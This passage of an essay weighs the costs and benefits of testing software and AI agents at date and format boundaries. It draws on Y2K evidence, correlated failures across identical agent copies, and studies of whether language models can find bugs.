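If a test costs $8,000 and catches 80 per cent of faults, testing the autumn hour saves about $32,000 a year, before the cost of repairs. The same test for the fault code saves $2,000 a year, so it pays for itself only if the system runs for more than four years.

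The chance of failure is the hardest number to estimate. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips to fail in 2000. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested 0.001 per cent, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The forecasts were at least 2,000 times too high, so it makes sense to test a small sample before testing everything. But a lack of failures so far doesn't justify an estimate of zero. After ten boundary crossings without a failure, the failure rate could still be 26 per cent.

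The cheapest option is to wait for a failure and then repair it, which people preparing for 2000 called "fix on failure". *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a Commerce Department report (Brown and Campbell, 1999), describes firms dividing their systems into "mission critical" and the rest. Firms left much of the non-critical work until last or until after the new year, because a fault is cheaper to find once it has caused a failure. In one survey, about 10 per cent of businesses planned to fix on failure for equipment with embedded chips. Brown and Campbell rule out fixing on failure where a failure would be irreversible and potentially catastrophic.

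Someone also has to notice the failure. Thomas describes PathLAN, a computer system used in nine British hospitals. After a decade of correct results, it began miscalculating women's dates of birth in January 2000. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were wrongly told they needed no further testing. Nobody found the fault until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies with the condition.

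### When every copy fails together

Suppose 1,000 identical agents cross a boundary, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the operator should expect to lose about ten agents. If they all depend on one shared fault, the operator loses either none or all of them:

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number lost | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of losing none | 0.004% | 99% |
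| Chance of losing more than 20 | About 0.15% | 1% |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 | Practically zero | 1% |

The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the average cost usually differs. Suppose staff can take over from 20 failed agents at a cost of $1,000 each, and every further failure does $50,000 of damage. Independent failures then cost about $10,000 per crossing on average. The shared fault costs about $490,000 on average, because in the one crossing in 100 where it appears, nobody can take over from the other 980 agents. Multiplying the harm from one failed agent by the average number of failures would miss this difference, so *h* has to be the total harm from all the copies that fail together.

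Backups help much less against shared faults. If an agent and its backup each fail independently 1 per cent of the time, both fail once in 10,000 crossings. If they have the same fault, both fail once in 100, as often as one agent alone. Even if only a tenth of each one's failures have a shared cause, both fail about once in 900 crossings. Thomas quotes a similar warning from 1999 about factory controllers, that "redundancy is no help here", because the backup has a similar design.

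Variety protects better. Brown and Campbell expected the great variety of business software to make simultaneous crashes less likely. But buying agents from several suppliers may not provide that variety, since the agents can all use the same language model or time-zone database.

It also helps if systems cross a boundary at different times, because a failure in the first can warn the operators of the rest. Thomas quotes an account of an aluminium plant whose control software calculated the date by subtracting the number of days already counted from 366. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the result was zero, which the software could not handle. The plant shut down, and its equipment was damaged. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the shutdown in time to switch to manual control, which saved millions of dollars. The account places the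 first plant in Western Australia in one sentence and in New Zealand in another. New Zealand makes more sense, because it reaches midnight two hours before Tasmania, while Western Australia reaches it three hours after.

Operators with agents in several time zones can get the same kind of warning about boundaries in local time if the first site to fail alerts the others. They can't get this warning about the 2038 limit on Unix time, because correctly set clocks reach it everywhere at once.

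### What Y2K cost

The year 2000 problem is the largest case of deciding how much to spend on a boundary that everyone crosses within a day, but nobody knows exactly how much the world spent. The Commerce Department put US spending at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident. The Senate committee also cites estimates of $134 billion from International Data Corporation (IDC) and $150 to $225 billion from Gartner. Worldwide estimates run from about $200 billion to $500 billion, and Thomas warns that they rest on little evidence.

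Comparisons between countries are more useful. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank set up, divided IDC's spending figures by the number of telephone lines, as a rough measure of how many digital systems each country had. Thomas gives three of the results:

| Country | Spending | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | $195 |
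| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

Across 50 countries, the amounts ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. The center found no significant difference in outcomes between countries that started early and those that started late.

The Senate committee's list of failures in Italy includes court computers in Naples and Venice, a court system in Bari that erased its 1999 data, and problems in 20 small-town governments. The American list is similar, with delayed benefits, failed cash registers and emergency-call problems. About 5 per cent of private firms in Britain had computer failures, compared with more than 15 per cent of small businesses in France, which hints that effort made a difference. But the committee doesn't explain how the figures were obtained, and the French figure covers only small businesses, which generally prepared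 less than large ones.

### The case that repairs prevented serious harm

Thomas, who led Deloitte's international work on the problem, bases this case mainly on faults that tests found before 2000. In mid-1997, Chrysler set the clocks at a car plant to 31 December 1999, and the security system would not let anyone in or out. In mid-1998, a Swedish utility moved the clocks in a nuclear reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and the reactor shut down. About a tenth of the machines that read Visa cards could not handle cards that expired after 1999.

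These examples show that serious faults existed and that testing could find them. They don't show how much harm the faults would have done if firms had waited, since some would have taken only an hour to repair. They are also a selection of the most striking cases. The stronger part of Thomas's argument is that a firm can cope with one broken system, but many firms would have needed the same programmers in the same week.

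### The case that most of the money was wasted

The economist John Quiggin argued publicly before 2000 that the Y2K danger was exaggerated. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) accepts that the work prevented some minor problems but concludes that most of the spending was wasteful. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italy repaired only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither it nor Italy had serious disruption.

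Many of the more than 23 million small businesses in the United States were unprepared, but few reported trouble. In surveys before the rollover, over 70 per cent of companies said they had already had year 2000 glitches, almost none of which the public had noticed. Quiggin infers that fixing systems only after they failed worked for most small firms and would have worked for most systems in large ones.

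Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available by mid-1999. Gartner had predicted that 35 per cent of failures would occur in 1999 and 65 per cent in 2000, so there should be about twice as many in 2000 as in 1999. Since no critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

This argument is weaker than it looks. A year with no critical failures is compatible, at the usual 5 per cent level, with a true average of up to three per year. Scaling that limit up by 65/35 gives between five and six for 2000. The 1999 failures were also of a different kind. Brown and Campbell note that errors before the new year often affected forecasting and scheduling, which may not be critical to an organisation's basic operation. Organisations had also repaired many critical systems by then, so the good record of those systems is little guide to what would have happened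 without the repairs.

Quiggin's explanation for the overspending is more convincing. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit if nothing happened and would be blamed, and perhaps sued, if something did, while one who recommended fixing everything could always attribute a quiet New Year to the repairs. The same incentives apply to anyone who approves an AI agent.

### Other explanations for the quiet New Year

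Late starters benefited from work that others had paid for. In 1996, repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code. Experts expected a shortage of programmers to push the cost above $4, but automated tools cut it to a few pennies, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center. Multinational companies also repaired systems abroad. *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*, a New York Times News Service story, reports that Motorola's $225 million budget included help for its Asian suppliers and overtime for staff who supported paging and radio networks in Italy.

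Quiggin replies that if waiting for other countries' repairs worked, Australia should have waited too. That is a fair criticism of Australia's spending, but it doesn't show that the repairs were unnecessary, because someone had to make them first. An operator today can rely on others to test a GPS receiver's firmware, because thousands of customers use it, but nobody else will test the operator's own prompts, tools and settings.

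Different dependence on computers probably explains some of the gap too, but not all of it. Quiggin calls this explanation absurd for a country like Italy, where computers were everywhere, and argues that less advanced countries should have had more of the old software that caused the trouble. Measuring spending per telephone line partly adjusts for dependence, and the United States still spent twice as much as Italy. The adjustment is crude, though, because it counts a line in a bank the same as one in a farmhouse.

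Finally, some countries that appeared to do nothing did take precautions. Many set their clocks back, ran equipment by hand or had extra staff on duty over the New Year. These measures cost little and prevented failures on the day, but left the date faults in place.

The evidence suggests that the last part of the spending achieved little, but not that the first part was unnecessary. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. In *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years later, Quiggin agrees that mission-critical systems needed repair. He objects mainly to treating everything else the same way, down to checking microwave ovens. A commenter who had written software for medical laboratories replied that simultaneous failures there could have delayed urgent tests and created a backlog of perishable samples. That is a good reason to give laboratories priority over offices, but not to check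 everything as thoroughly. No government published a serious comparison of costs and benefits, so we can't say how much less spending would have been enough.

### Do AI agents need boundary tests of their own?

One view is that these are ordinary software bugs and that ordinary testing is enough. Most documented failures at encoding boundaries did come from ordinary code, and AI agents depend on plenty of it. *What we can learn from how programmers debug their code* (2021) collected bugs that programmers had recently dealt with, 84.3 per cent of them from commercial projects. The bugs included time-zone errors and wrong units, along with many unrelated faults. Programmers generally took longer to locate a fault than to fix it. PathLAN shows that silent failure isn't unique to AI either.

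Others argue that learned components need separate tests because their faults are not in any line of code, so a programmer reviewing the code would miss them. A network that outputs a heading as one number must be badly wrong for some headings, even if every line of its code is correct. The Boston hospital's models got worse when the record codes changed, but nothing crashed. Many language models ignored timestamps in their input. These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often they happen in working agents or how much harm they do.

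A third group expects capable AI to find and repair most boundary faults cheaply. *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA on real bugs from widely used Python libraries, including the data library Pandas. All three models found an error in how Pandas built a multi-level index and a mismatch between data types. ChatGPT and Claude identified root causes more consistently than LLaMA, especially when the prompt included supporting context.

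The test was easier than searching a whole system because the researchers had already picked out the faulty snippets. The Pandas bugs also date from versions 0.19.0 and 0.19.2, so the models may have seen the published fixes in training. But models have become much better at programming since the test, so the results probably understate what AI can do now. Repair costs also fell before 2000, which is a precedent for cheap automated repair.

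Even cheap repairs need tests. Brown and Campbell report estimates that testing made up as much as half the cost of year 2000 work, and that 5 to 10 per cent of software was still defective after repair and extensive checking. Some repairs also caused failures. According to Thomas, a faulty fix stopped the Pentagon from processing any satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. In Milwaukee, a year 2000 software update filled the telephone directory's government listings with errors, and the publisher agreed to reprint the listings.

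An AI that only reads code will also miss changes outside the code. A program that converted Sentinel-2 images correctly in 2021 had no bug, but it gave wrong values after the format changed in January 2022. Finding that fault required the supplier's notice or the new data.

The three views therefore apply to different parts of an agent. Ordinary tests suit its date and unit code, but testing what the model does with the values it receives requires running the agent. AI can make both kinds of test cheaper, which would make more boundaries worth testing. For example, if it cut the cost of the fault-code test from $8,000 to $500, the test would pay for itself within four months.

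If one model writes the date code, repairs it and writes the tests, it can also repeat the same mistake in all three, such as misunderstanding the hour that repeats when clocks go back. The expected answers, at least, should come from another source, such as an official table of clock changes or a person who has worked them out by hand.
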